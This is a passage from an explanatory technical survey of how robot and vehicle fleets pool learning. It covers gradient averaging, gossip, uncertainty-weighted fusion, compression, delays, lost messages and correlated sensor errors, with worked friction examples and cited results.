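3. The learner fine-tunes the policy to imitate the recorded actions in the store, and draws the retrieved stretches more often.
4. The updated policy goes back to the robots after every 500 training steps.

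The learner imitates only successful runs, and it uses failures only to choose which of those runs to train on. For instance, if one robot topples the lid of a phone box, the fleet trains more on runs in which a robot placed the lid correctly.

Each one-second piece of a successful run has a priority, and the learner draws pieces in proportion to it. After each failure that finds a match, the rule is

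- new priority = 0.88 × old priority + overlap

where the overlap is the fraction of the piece that lies inside a retrieved stretch. A new piece starts at 0.5. If a failure retrieves all of it, its priority rises to 1.44, while a piece that the failure doesn't retrieve falls to 0.44, so the learner draws the retrieved piece about three times as often. The 0.88 acts as a forgetting factor, with an effective memory of about eight failures.

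The team tested each final policy in 120 trials, split between two robots that had supplied no training data.

| Task | Robots in training | After demonstrations | After human corrections | After fleet learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arrangement | 16 | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Clothes folding | 16 | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Phone charging | 16 | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Stool assembly | 32 | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
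| Phone packaging | 96 | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% |

Only phone packaging used all 96 robots. Its improvement, from 95 successes in 120 trials to 118, is too large to explain by chance. Flower arrangement improved by one success, which is not evidence of a real improvement by itself. Averaged over the five tasks, human corrections had already raised success from 36.3% to 81.0% before the robots began learning from their own runs, so much of the final policies' performance still comes from human teaching.

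Learning from the fleet's own runs sometimes made a policy worse. With eight robots in training, phone packaging fell from 79.2% to 70.8% and stool assembly from 81.7% to 75.0%. With two robots, phone charging fell from 60.0% to 40.0%. Yu and colleagues suggest that small fleets may not collect enough varied successes to match the failures they meet. Larger fleets also supplied more data because each robot worked for the same time, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more robots from the effect of more data.

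The choice of what to replay mattered as much. In phone packaging with 16 robots, the full method reached 86.7%. When the team switched off retrieval and replayed all successes equally, the result was 64.2%, well below the starting policy. The paper proves that imitating successes improves a policy, but only for one small update on successes that the current policy has just produced. The experiment made many updates and used recordings from older versions too, and the conclusion evidently doesn't hold under those conditions.

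In the main experiment, 96 robots recorded 9,834 runs over a working day. On average, something failed on at least one robot every 22 minutes, with causes ranging from flat batteries to a computer running out of memory. The software restarted the affected robot's program while the others carried on, and faults took up 1.3% of total robot time. The team estimates that waiting for every robot to finish before each update would have yielded only a third as many runs.

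The restarts could also corrupt the data. A command computed from a robot's old camera image could arrive after the restart, and the recording would then pair an action with the wrong image. This wouldn't trigger an error message, so the learner would train on the mismatched pair. To prevent this, the software attaches an identifier to each message and discards those from the earlier process.

### What the human labels filter out

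The operators' labels keep the actions of failed runs out of the training data, so a robot that keeps dropping the phone can't teach the rest of the fleet to do the same. In the 96-robot run, two robots failed in most of their attempts, and only their successes could serve as examples.

A label records only the outcome of a run. The operator sees that the phone is in the box, but doesn't check whether the recorded images and joint positions are accurate, or whether the robot succeeded by luck. A wrong label would also go undetected. If an operator marks a failure as a success, the failed run's actions enter the shared store. After the opposite mistake, the learner loses a good example and starts practising for a problem that didn't occur.

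Yu and colleagues didn't test either case. Nobody tampered with the robots' recordings, and the experiments included no deliberately false labels. The identifiers on the messages guard against leftovers from a crashed program, but the team did not test them against a robot that sends invented data under its own valid identifier. The study is good evidence that a large fleet can improve a shared policy in a day, but it doesn't show how false data from a peer would affect that learning.

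This filter would be hard to replicate in a car fleet. Operators in the robot hall could see the outcome of every run, about 24 a minute across all the robots, but no one is at the bridge to check a car's reported friction coefficient of 0.80.

Testing every new version would be hard too. A phone packaging trial takes two to three minutes, so a full test of 120 trials takes four to six robot-hours, and the training run lasted only seven or eight hours. The robots therefore worked with versions that nobody had fully tested, and the published success rates are for the versions the team froze at the end. In a hall with operators watching, the likely result of a bad version is a dropped phone.

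### Robotaxis and road cars

A bad software update can kill someone on public roads, and robotaxi companies appear to work closer to batch learning. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in ten American metropolitan areas, combined a fast restriction with a slower system change after an incident in Austin. A video showed one of its cars stopping near railway tracks as a train approached. Waymo said the car had made a controlled stop more than 2.5 metres from the tracks. According to CBS News' *Waymo launches pothole data-sharing program in Austin*, the company temporarily restricted travel through similar crossings while it reviewed the incident and refined its system.

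A restriction like this changes where the cars may go, and engineers can impose it without retraining anything. Refining the system changes how the cars behave at every crossing, so it takes more care and time. Friction warnings, such as those from Volkswagen's platform, can also reach cars quickly because they don't require a new software release.

Slow, careful releases don't prevent a whole fleet from sharing one mistake. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that Waymo issued a recall in June 2026 after several incidents in which its cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. The recall covered nearly 4,000 vehicles, not just those that had entered a site, as one would expect of cars that share a driving model. If one of them misjudges a closed ramp, any other that arrives there will probably misjudge it too.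 Human drivers also miss closures, but one driver's mistake doesn't make the next driver more likely to repeat it. Testing before release makes such errors rarer, but no test can include every arrangement of cones, barriers and signs.

Shared observations would have helped with only part of this problem. The first car to enter a site could warn the other cars about that ramp within seconds, which would correct their state estimates. But the model would still contain the error, and the cars would be just as likely to drive past the next unreported closure.

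Waymo shares some road observations, mainly for others to use. In a 2026 pilot in Austin, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Atlanta, it reports potholes its cars detect to city and state transport departments through Waze, a navigation app owned by Google. Waze users in those cities can also see the reports and, according to CBS News, verify them to make the data more accurate. The stated aim is to get roads repaired, not to change how Waymo's cars drive.

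This check is possible for a pothole because it stays in place and any passing driver can see it, but ice on a bridge may melt before a second driver arrives.

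## What does a fleet gain by pooling what its members learn?

Pooling can help an agent because averaging many reports cancels much of their random error, and because peers can supply data about roads the agent has never driven. Both benefits depend on the agents facing similar conditions and, if there is no server, on which agents can communicate with each other.

### A server that averages gradients

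Suppose three cars share a prediction of 0.80 for the icy bridge and then measure 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. With half the squared error as the loss, their gradients are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. A server averages these to 0.55, takes one step of size 0.5, and sends the new prediction, 0.525, to every car.

*Optimal Distributed Online Prediction Using Mini-Batches* (Dekel, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues, 2010) analyses this kind of learning for agents that all draw their data from one unchanging distribution. Suppose *m* agents make *T* predictions each. If every agent learns alone, its regret is of order √*T*, so the fleet's total is of order *m*√*T*. If the agents pool their gradients, the total is of order √(*mT*), the same as for a single computer fast enough to process all the data. For 100 agents and 10,000 rounds, pooling reduces the total regret from about 10,000 to about 1,000, ignoring constants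 and communication delay.

The gain comes from reducing noise. For a smooth convex loss, the expected regret of gradient descent on *n* data points is at most

- *D*²*L* + √2 · *Dσ*√*n*

where *D* is again the width of the allowed range, *L* limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the gradients. (This form of the bound applies when the best prediction lies inside the range.) Averaging 100 independent gradients, all computed at the same prediction, divides *σ* by 10. The learner can then take larger steps without chasing noise. In the friction example *D* and *L* are 1, and *σ* is 0.1, the standard deviation of a report. The step size that goes with this bound is 0.41 in round 100 for a car on its own, and 0.88 for a pool of 100 cars.

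Averaging doesn't reduce the first term, *D*²*L*. With that term included, the bound on the total regret is about 1,514 for 100 separate cars and 241 for the pool, so pooling lowers the bound by a factor of about six rather than ten. The factor approaches ten as the number of rounds grows.

The √*m* saving is guaranteed for every smooth convex loss, but some problems allow a larger one. Estimating the friction of a single bridge is an easy case, because an average of *n* reports has an expected excess loss of only *σ*²/(2*n*). With *σ*² = 1 and 100 cars, a car that averages only its own reports has a total expected regret of about 4.9 after 10,000 rounds, leaving out the first round, when nobody has data. If the cars average all their reports together, the total for each car is about 0.05.

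A real fleet also needs a procedure for agents that work at different speeds. In *Robust Distributed Online Prediction* (2010), Dekel, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues have each agent periodically send the server the sum of its gradients, the number of data points behind that sum, and the version of the prediction it was using. The server ignores sums based on an old version. Once it has enough gradients, it divides their total by the number of data points, updates the prediction and broadcasts it. Agents can join, leave or slow down without stopping the others. The procedure does not check whether a gradient is plausible.

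### When the agents face different conditions

These savings depend on one prediction being right for every car. If half the cars drive on ice and half on dry asphalt, the pooled prediction settles at 0.50, which is wrong for every car however much data the fleet collects. After a few readings, each car would have predicted better by learning alone.

Smaller differences matter too, once a car has data of its own. Suppose worn tyres give one car 0.05 less grip than the fleet average. If the car adopts that average, its estimate has a squared error of at least 0.0025, however many cars contribute. The average of its own *n* readings has an expected squared error of 0.01/*n*. So the fleet average is more accurate while the car has three or fewer readings, and the car's own average is at least as accurate once it has four.

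Qiu, Zhang and Achddou (2026), in *Decentralized Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Feedback Delays*, allow the agents' losses to differ in any way. They prove that even without delays, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order *m*√*T*, so the √*m* reduction in regret disappears.

Communication can still help under Qiu and colleagues' measure of regret, which scores each agent's prediction on the whole fleet's losses, not just its own. A car that has only driven on dry roads and predicts 0.80 for everyone does badly on this measure, since half the fleet is on ice. Its regret grows in proportion to *T*, and only messages from other cars can reduce it. This measure makes sense for a model that has to work on every road, but not for one car's estimate of its own grip.

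### Learning without a server

Agents without a server can use *gossip*, in which each agent repeatedly averages its value with those of its direct neighbours. Yuan and colleagues combine gossip with online gradient descent. In every round, each agent takes a gradient step on its own data, then replaces its prediction with a weighted average of its own result and its neighbours'.

Three cars, A, B and C, are in a line, and A and C can each communicate only with B. Each car gives every neighbour a weight of 1/3 and itself the remainder, so the cars' own weights are 2/3 for A and C and 1/3 for B. All three predict 0.80. Then A crosses the ice and measures 0.20, while B and C have no new data.

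| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reading | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After A's gradient step (size 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After one gossip round | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| After two | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| After three | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| After many | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A's reading takes two rounds to reach C. The average of the three predictions stays at 0.70 throughout, because the weights each car gives out add up to 1, and so do the weights it receives. Gossip has improved the predictions of B and C, but it has moved the prediction of A, the only car that has touched the ice, further from the true value of 0.20.

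The *spectral gap* describes how fast a network reaches agreement. It is one minus the largest fraction of the disagreement that can remain after a round of gossip. That fraction is the second-largest singular value of the weight matrix. For the three cars it is 2/3, so the gap is 1/3.

In a fully connected network with equal weights, every agent has the exact average after one round, so the gap is 1. In a ring, each agent receives predictions from only two neighbours. In the table, the ring's weights are 1/3, and each prediction sent to one neighbour counts as one message.

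| Network | Messages per round | Spectral gap | Rounds to cut disagreement to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, fully connected | 90 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 agents in a ring | 20 | 0.13 | 34 |
| 100 agents, fully connected | 9,900 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 agents in a ring | 200 | 0.0013 | about 3,500 |

The ring sends few messages per round, but with 100 agents it needs about 700,000 in total to reach the 1% level in the worst case, compared with 9,900 in the fully connected network.

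Qiu and colleagues use a faster gossip method, in which each agent also extrapolates from its previous value. With slightly different weights, this method is guaranteed to reach the 1% level on the ring of 100 within about 640 rounds. Their regret bound grows only with one over the fourth root of the spectral gap, so it is five to six times as large for this ring as for a fully connected network.

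The method reacts slowly, though its penalty seems small for such a sparse network. Each agent keeps its prediction fixed for a block of rounds while the gossip runs. On this ring, a block lasts about 900 rounds. A fleet that has to react to ice within minutes would need very frequent rounds or a better-connected network.

Agents can also copy one another instead of averaging. *Robust Distributed Online Prediction* describes a serverless design in which an agent switches to a neighbour's prediction rule if the neighbour reports that its rule has had more updates, and the agent does not check that report. Dekel and colleagues use this to spread the most updated rule quickly, so that agents work from the same rule and can add up their gradients.

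### Weighting predictions by their uncertainty

Plain gossip went wrong for car A because it gave B and C, which had no readings, as much weight as A. Gaussian processes can fix this because each of their predictions comes with a variance. The agents can exchange predictions and variances instead of raw data, which also avoids inverting one huge matrix for all the fleet's reports.

Suppose A has two icy readings, and so predicts 0.267 with a variance of 0.0044. B and C still have their starting estimate of 0.80 with a variance of 0.04. Three standard rules for combining the predictions give very different answers:

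| Rule | Combined prediction |
|---|---|
| Mixture of experts (equal weights) | 0.62 |
| Product of experts (weights of one over the variance) | 0.36 |
| Bayesian committee machine | 0.27 |

The product of experts gives A a weight of 225 and B and C 25 each, as a Kalman filter would. But B and C have no evidence for 0.80. They are repeating the assumption that A also started with, so the rule counts it three times. The Bayesian committee machine subtracts the two extra copies and arrives at A's own prediction.

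### COIN-GP

In *COIN-GP*, Yang and colleagues extend this idea to sensors that each measure only part of a moving system. The sensors must estimate the system's current state and learn an unknown function that governs how it moves. Each one sends its neighbours its current estimate of that function and the variance of its own Gaussian process, but no data.

The weights depend on the variances of both sender and receiver. For a quantity that isn't changing, such as the friction in the example, the version that the team simulated amounts to

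- estimate = (1 − *ϖ*) × own prediction + *ϖ* × weighted average of the neighbours' estimates

where *ϖ* is the agent's present variance divided by its starting variance. Each neighbour's weight is proportional to 1/(*σ*² + *w*²), where *σ*² is the neighbour's variance and *w* is the limit on a report's error from the Gaussian process bound. Car A has *ϖ* = 0.11, so it relies almost entirely on its own prediction. B and C have *ϖ* = 1 and rely entirely on their neighbours. If *w* is 0.1 and the three cars in the line repeat this calculation, all of them end up at 0.27, whereas plain gossip took them to 0.70.

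The team tested the method on a simulated system with four sensors, two of which collected no data. They ran the simulation 100 times, for 500 time steps each, with different starting estimates and system behaviour. The two sensors that collected data kept only their latest 20 samples, and each communication link failed 20% of the time. The table leaves out two further rules.

| Method | Mean prediction error |
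|---|---|
| COIN-GP | 0.075 |
| Bayesian committee machine | 0.096 |
| Product of experts | 0.099 |
| Mixture of experts | 0.115 |
| Neural networks, equal weights | 0.123 |
| Neural networks, no cooperation | 0.124 |
| Gaussian processes, no cooperation | 0.125 |

COIN-GP's error was 40% lower than that of Gaussian processes working alone, and it also performed best when no links failed. Most of the benefit went to the two sensors without data, whose error fell by more than half. The other two did about as well as alone, or slightly better. With equal weights, the sensors without data worsened the others' estimates.

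The neural networks were about as accurate as the Gaussian processes when each sensor worked alone, but they gained almost nothing from cooperation. They had no variances to exchange, so the sensors couldn't distinguish trained neighbours from untrained ones. One rule missing from the table, a refinement of the Bayesian committee machine, failed with an average error above 1,000. It divides by a total weight that can come close to zero when lost messages leave a sensor with only uninformed neighbours.

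Weighting by uncertainty had a clear advantage in this test, but the test was small. All four sensors were learning the same function, so the test provides no evidence about fleets whose members face different conditions.

### Choosing which peers to use

A peer's variance shows how much relevant data it has, but not whether its predictions are good. In *Quality or Quantity?*, Yang and colleagues therefore have each agent score its peers before using their predictions. The greedy version of the method uses only the highest-scoring peer, while the adaptive version uses every peer whose score is close enough to the highest.

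In a first test, four agents each held data from a different part of a curve. The adaptive version used one agent in the middle of each part and two near the boundaries, and it was more accurate than the methods that always used all four.

The team then tested fleets of 8 and 16 agents on two benchmark datasets of 10,000 points each, KIN40K and POL. Each agent could store 100 points and communicate with every other agent. On KIN40K, both versions had lower errors than all the rival methods. On POL, the greedy version did best with 16 agents, but with 8 agents the Bayesian committee machine slightly overtook it after about 6,000 points. The gain in speed was more consistent. With 16 agents, a round of predictions on KIN40K took 36 milliseconds with the greedy version and 155 milliseconds with the product of experts.

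The team calls the score "error-informed" because it uses the differences between a peer's predictions and the peer's own stored readings. But the paper proves that these differences, weighted by the kernel, add up to the peer's prediction, apart from a constant factor. The score is therefore high when a peer's nearby data move its prediction far from the starting mean, and when the peer stores few distant points. It measures how safely the agent can ignore those distant points, not how close the prediction is to the truth.

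For example, suppose two peers take the same number of readings in the same places, and the starting mean is 0.80. If one peer's readings are all 0.20 and the other's are all 0.70, the first peer scores six times as high because its readings are six times as far from 0.80. This is the right result if the bridge is icy, but if it is dry, the higher score goes to the peer with the broken sensor.

Neither paper covers peers that lie. Both methods rely on peers to describe their data truthfully, although *COIN-GP* limits the effect of a false variance. Suppose car C has no readings but reports a prediction of 0.80 with a variance of 0.0001. Under the product of experts, B's prediction for the icy bridge becomes 0.79. Under COIN-GP it settles at about 0.60, which is still three times the true value. The increase is smaller because the *w*² in COIN-GP's formula stops any neighbour's weight from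 growing without limit.

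## What do limited bandwidth, delay and lost messages cost?

Agents can pool only what their radio links deliver, and how much a poor link limits them depends mainly on what they send. A friction report fits in a few bytes and stays useful for minutes. A camera image takes millions of bytes, and the position of a moving car is out of date within a fraction of a second.

### Images, features or object lists

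Cars can communicate directly through C-V2X (cellular vehicle-to-everything), a family of radio standards for links between vehicles and roadside equipment. Cars within range share the same channel, and the table assumes one car's share is 1 megabit per second, a round figure for illustration. The camera resolution and number of laser beams match those in *CooperScene* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026), and the other sizes are plausible assumptions.

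| Content of one message | Size | Needed for ten a second | Time to send one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image, 5.4 million pixels at 1 byte | 5.4 MB | 432 Mbit/s | 43 s |
| Laser scan, 128 beams × 1,024 directions at 16 bytes | 2.1 MB | 168 Mbit/s | 17 s |
| Features, 100 × 100 map cells with 32 numbers at 2 bytes | 0.64 MB | 51 Mbit/s | 5 s |
| List of 20 objects at 40 bytes | 800 bytes | 0.064 Mbit/s | 6 ms |
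| Friction report (place, time, value, variance) | 20 bytes | 0.0016 Mbit/s | 0.2 ms |

Only the object list and the friction report fit. Ordinary image compression might shrink the picture tenfold, but it would still be far too large.

Wu and colleagues equipped three cars and a roadside unit with commercial C-V2X radios and measured throughput, delay and packet loss while the sensors were running. They conclude that the features exchanged by published methods often need orders of magnitude more bandwidth than each car gets. Many of the published gains from sharing features therefore depend on more bandwidth than today's cars have.

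Object lists take little bandwidth because each sender has already discarded most of its data. If a pedestrian is half hidden behind a van, two cars might each get too few laser reflections to detect her, so neither lists her, even though the combined reflections might have been enough. Hu and colleagues identify this as the main limit of late fusion, which can't recover an object that every sender missed. They find that feature sharing often detects objects better than list sharing in matched tests, and they treat raw data mainly as a near-upper bound on what sharing could achieve.

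The European standard, *Collective Perception Service* (European Telecommunications Standards Institute, ETSI, 2023), uses object lists. Each message contains basic information about the sender, what its sensors can do, the objects it has detected, and the regions of road it has observed. Without the regions, a receiver couldn't tell whether an empty list meant that the road was clear or that the sender had no view of it. Cars typically send between one and ten of these messages a second.

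An agent can send features for only part of the scene, a compromise between full feature maps and bare lists. Hu and colleagues describe a design in which a car asks peers with a better view for data about the regions where its own detections are uncertain. Choosing and compressing the data takes computing time, though, and Wu and colleagues point out that this makes the data older when it arrives.

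### Sending the remainder later

A peer that shares model updates can shorten them too, for instance by sending only the largest changes. If it discards the rest, the receivers may never learn about a change that is small each day but always in the same direction. With *error feedback*, the peer prevents this by saving whatever it left out and adding it to its next message.

Suppose a car's readings lower its predicted friction by 0.10 a day on a bridge and 0.04 a day on the approach road, and the link carries one number a day.

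| Day | Unsent changes (bridge, approach) | Message | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10, −0.04 | bridge −0.10 | 0, −0.04 |
| 2 | −0.10, −0.08 | bridge −0.10 | 0, −0.08 |
| 3 | −0.10, −0.12 | approach −0.12 | −0.10, 0 |
| 4 | −0.20, −0.04 | bridge −0.20 | 0, −0.04 |

After four days, the peers have received the full −0.40 change for the bridge and −0.12 of the −0.16 change for the approach. Without error feedback, they would have received none of the change for the approach.

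*Revisiting Decentralized Online Convex Optimization with Compressed Communication* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of this idea. Each agent keeps a copy of what its neighbours have received from it so far. It subtracts that copy from its current values, sends a compressed version of the difference, and adds what it sent to the copy. Anything left out is then part of the next difference.

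### How much compression adds to regret

Theorists describe a compressor by a quality *ω* between 0 and 1. If **x** is the full message and *C*(**x**) the shortened one, then

- expected |*C*(**x**) − **x**|² ≤ (1 − *ω*)|**x**|²

When *ω* = 1, compression loses nothing. A compressor that keeps the largest tenth of the numbers has an *ω* of at least 0.1, because those numbers account for at least a tenth of the total squared size.

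Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Regret for Communication-Efficient Decentralized Online Learning* (a different team from the one behind *COIN-GP*), prove a regret bound for *n* agents that exchange compressed messages by gossip. For convex losses it is of order

- *ω*^(−1/2) · *n* · *ρ*^(−1/4) · √*T*

up to logarithmic factors, where *ρ* is the spectral gap. A known lower bound has the same form, so no algorithm can improve on this by more than those factors. The best earlier upper bounds, including the one by Zhou and colleagues, depended much more heavily on the network. For *ρ* = 0.01, a sparse network, the factors are:

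| Loss | Earlier network factor | New network factor |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | *ρ*^(−1) = 100 | *ρ*^(−1/4) ≈ 3.2 |
| Strongly convex | *ρ*^(−2) = 10,000 | *ρ*^(−1/2) = 10 |

The new bounds also contain an extra logarithm of 1/*ρ*, which raises 3.2 to about 6.8 and 10 to about 46, but the improvement is still large.

Extrapolation speeds up ordinary gossip but also magnifies compression errors. The new algorithm therefore has each agent repeatedly compress and send what the earlier messages left out, until the error is tiny, before the agents take the next averaging step.

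This repetition makes the algorithm slow to react. With 100 agents, *ρ* = 0.01 and *ω* = 0.1, the settings in the proof keep every prediction fixed for about 53,000 rounds, or almost an hour and a half at ten rounds a second. A new reading enters the gossip only when the next block begins, and it affects predictions only when that block ends. Even the car that took the reading could not use it for about one and a half to three hours, and the ice on the bridge may have melted by then.

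The formula also implies that compression reduces the data sent per round but leaves the total needed for a given guarantee about the same. Average regret per round shrinks like 1/√(*ωT*), so an agent that sends a tenth of the numbers each round needs ten times as many rounds. This is the worst case. When a few numbers account for most of an update, which is common, compression raises regret much less than the bound allows.

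### Staying silent until something changes

An agent can also save bandwidth by sending fewer messages. In *event-triggered* sending, it remembers the last value it sent and sends a new one only when the current value differs from it by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, a car that has reported a friction estimate of 0.80 sends nothing while its estimate remains between 0.75 and 0.85. Its peers can infer from the silence that the estimate is still in that range.

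ETSI's rules for object lists work in a similar way. *Scalable Cooperative Perception for Connected and Automated Driving* explains that a car decides whether to include an object based on factors such as the object's position and speed. If the threshold were 4 metres of movement, a car would report a vehicle moving at 15 metres a second about every 0.3 seconds, and would hardly ever report a parked one. Objects cross their thresholds at different moments, which can lead to many small messages, each with its own overhead. A sender can reduce that overhead by also including objects that are about to cross their thresholds.

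Peers can learn from a car's silence only if its messages reliably arrive. If the link fails just as the bridge freezes, the peers receive nothing and go on assuming good grip. A minimum sending rate reduces this risk. If every car sends at least one message a second, several seconds without one indicate that the link has broken or the car has driven out of range.

### Learning from late feedback

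Delayed feedback makes a learning agent keep correcting mistakes it has already corrected. For example, suppose a car predicts a friction of 0.80 for a road where the true value is 0.20. If it uses gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 and receives each measurement two rounds late, its first nine predictions are 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.50, 0.20, 0, 0, 0 and 0.10. The fifth prediction is exactly right, but corrections for the earlier, higher predictions are still arriving and push the next one down to zero. Smaller steps avoid the overshoot but make the car learn more slowly.

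Qiu and colleagues analyse the case where delays vary and nobody knows them in advance. An agent may not know which round a late gradient belongs to. The right step size depends on the total delay, which the agents estimate through gossip as they go. They can do this because each agent can count the gradients it is still waiting for in each round, and the sum of those counts over all rounds equals its total delay.

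For convex losses their regret bound is, up to logarithms, of order

- *n*√*d* + *n* · *ρ*^(−1/4) · √*T*

where *d* is the total delay of an average agent. If every gradient is ten rounds late, *d* is 10*T* and the first term is about 3.2 *n*√*T*. A spectral gap of 0.01 gives the second term the same size, so a ten-round delay and a sparse network cost about the same. Quadrupling the delay only doubles its term.

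The two effects add up instead of multiplying. An earlier bound multiplied the delay term by *n*/*ρ*², which is a million for 100 agents and a gap of 0.01. Qiu and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that their result can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors. It covers only delays in an agent's own feedback and assumes that messages between agents arrive on time.

### Old positions

Delay does more immediate harm to state estimates. A car moving at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) covers 4.5 metres, about its own length, in 300 milliseconds. If a peer's report of the car's position is that old, the reported outline no longer overlaps the real car.

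Researchers score detections by overlap, the area that the predicted and true outlines share divided by the area they cover together. Common tests require a minimum overlap of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. For a car 4.5 metres long that is moving at 15 metres a second, an uncorrected report fails these tests very quickly:

| Required overlap | Largest position error | Largest delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.4 m | 160 ms |
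| 0.5 | 1.5 m | 100 ms |
| 0.7 | 0.8 m | 53 ms |

Badly synchronized clocks have the same effect. Wu and colleagues note that three widely used datasets have timing errors of 30 to 50 milliseconds between agents. At 15 metres per second, these errors alone shift a car's reported position by 0.45 to 0.75 metres, which is nearly all the displacement the strictest test allows.

A receiver can correct most of the error if the report includes a time and a speed. It moves the reported car forward by speed times delay, which removes the 4.5-metre error if the speed is constant. If the car has been braking at 8 m/s², roughly the limit on dry asphalt, the corrected position is off by only 0.36 metres. Features are harder to correct because they describe a whole scene in which some things move and others don't.

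An uncorrected delay can also make the receiver's software detect cars that don't exist. If the receiver's own sensors detect a car and a peer reports the same car 4.5 metres further back, the software may treat the two detections as separate vehicles. *EgoRefine* (2026) compares several feature-sharing methods at delays of 200 and 400 milliseconds. The rival methods produced duplicated and missing vehicles as well as position errors, especially in dense moving traffic.

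*Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (2026) measures how much such errors reduce overall performance. It compares an existing method, LRCP, with a new one, each with and without lost packets. Higher scores are better.

| Delay | LRCP | LRCP, lost packets | New method | New method, lost packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.669 | 0.655 | 0.664 | 0.652 |
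| 100 ms | 0.664 | 0.648 | 0.654 | 0.643 |
| 300 ms | 0.652 | 0.628 | 0.640 | 0.629 |
| 500 ms | 0.603 | 0.598 | 0.635 | 0.622 |

A half-second delay lowers LRCP's score by about 10% and the new method's by about 4%. The new method uses late features only for a cautious correction, so a wrong estimate of where objects have moved does less damage. This also makes it slightly less accurate when messages arrive promptly.

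The 10% loss, for a delay in which a car moves 7.5 metres, is an average that includes parked cars and objects the receiver can see for itself, and delay has little effect on those. The loss is probably much larger for a fast car hidden from the receiver's view, which is when a peer's report matters most.

### Lost messages

In the same experiment, losing packets without delay lowered both scores by only about 2%. The effect of losses depends heavily on how they are distributed. *LR-V2X* (2026) describes a test on two real driving datasets in which software deletes each packet independently at random, and a separate test with losses in bursts. If a fifth of packets are lost independently, the chance of losing a given five in a row is about one in 3,000, but a lorry that blocks the signal for half a second can cause five losses in a row every time it passes.

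In gossip, a lost message can shift the result permanently. In the earlier example with three cars in a line, car A had measured ice and held 0.50, while B and C held 0.80, for an average of 0.70. If B's message reaches A but A's message to B is lost, and B uses its own value in place of A's, then A moves to 0.60 as before while B stays at 0.80. The average is now 0.73 because part of A's evidence about the ice has been lost, and further gossip will move all three cars toward that figure.

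*Distributed Consensus, Optimization, and Learning under Communication Constraints* (Chen, Michelusi and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents need an extra mechanism to compensate for such losses. For example, A could wait for confirmation that B has received its message, and if the exchange fails, both cars could skip it. Error feedback needs similar protection, because if a message disappears, the sender's copy of what its neighbours have received is wrong and the sender won't resend the missing part.

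Random link failures don't have to slow learning much. For strongly convex losses, Chen and colleagues list a method whose squared error falls in proportion to 1/*t* after *t* rounds, even with random failures. Noise in the messages slows the rate to 1/√*t*, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds instead of ten times as many. However, a noisy round can be much quicker because the radios spend less time on error correction and resending. Resending a lost packet means it arrives late, which matters less for a friction report than for the position of a moving car.

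Losing more reports from some vehicles than from others also biases the average. Suppose half a fleet is on icy mountain roads with a friction coefficient of 0.20 and half is on dry lowland roads with a coefficient of 0.80. If a server receives 20% of the mountain reports and 80% of the lowland ones, the average of what it receives is 0.68, but the true average is 0.50. Chen and colleagues describe the same bias towards frequent participants in systems that average models. Collecting more reports doesn't remove the bias, but the server can correct for it if it knows how often each group's reports arrive.

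### Saving bandwidth leaves less to check

Almost every method of saving bandwidth removes information a receiver could have used to detect a false report. Compact features, for example, are nearly as hard to inspect as a bare friction value, and a dishonest peer can exploit that.

Event-triggered sending removes confirmations. Suppose cars report the friction on a bridge only when it differs from the latest published value. The first car reports 0.20, which indicates ice, and nine more find the same and stay silent. Then a faulty or dishonest car reports 0.80. A car approaching the bridge has one report for ice and one against, instead of ten and one, and can't tell whether the nine silent cars agreed with the first or never crossed the bridge.

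Standards engineers have also considered letting a car leave out objects that other cars have recently reported. This reduces the load on the channel in heavy traffic, but it also removes the second report that could confirm or contradict the first. If one car reports a false object first, other cars may then fail to report what is really there.

Leaving out confirmations of friction reports saves little bandwidth. A thousand confirmations of 20 bytes each take up 20 kilobytes, about 1% of the size of one laser scan. Images and features are too large for every peer to send, so a fleet has to choose which ones to check. A receiver could request the full data behind a few randomly chosen reports. This would use little bandwidth on average, and a dishonest peer could not predict which of its reports would need supporting evidence.

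## What goes wrong when peers are honest but mistaken?

A fleet can reach wrong conclusions even when every message arrives and every sender is truthful. Its sensors may share an error, a correct reading may be tagged with the wrong position, and agents may count the same report several times. The fleet's decisions may also keep it from discovering a mistake.

### Errors the whole fleet shares

Averaging reports removes less error when the errors are *correlated*, meaning that they tend to go the same way at the same time. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, give the general formula for two estimates. If their weights are *K* and *L*, which add up to 1, the variance of the combined estimate is

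- *K*²*P*₁ + 2*KLP*₁₂ + *L*²*P*₂

Here *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the two variances, and *P*₁₂ is the covariance, the average product of the two errors. It is zero when the errors are unrelated. For *n* equally weighted reports with variance *R*, and a correlation of *r* between any two errors, the same reasoning gives

- *R*(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

More reports shrink the second part, but *Rr* remains. The table uses the earlier report variance of 0.01.

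| Reports | Standard deviation of the average, *r* = 0 | Standard deviation of the average, *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.045 |

With a correlation of only 0.2, a thousand cars are worth no more than five independent ones.

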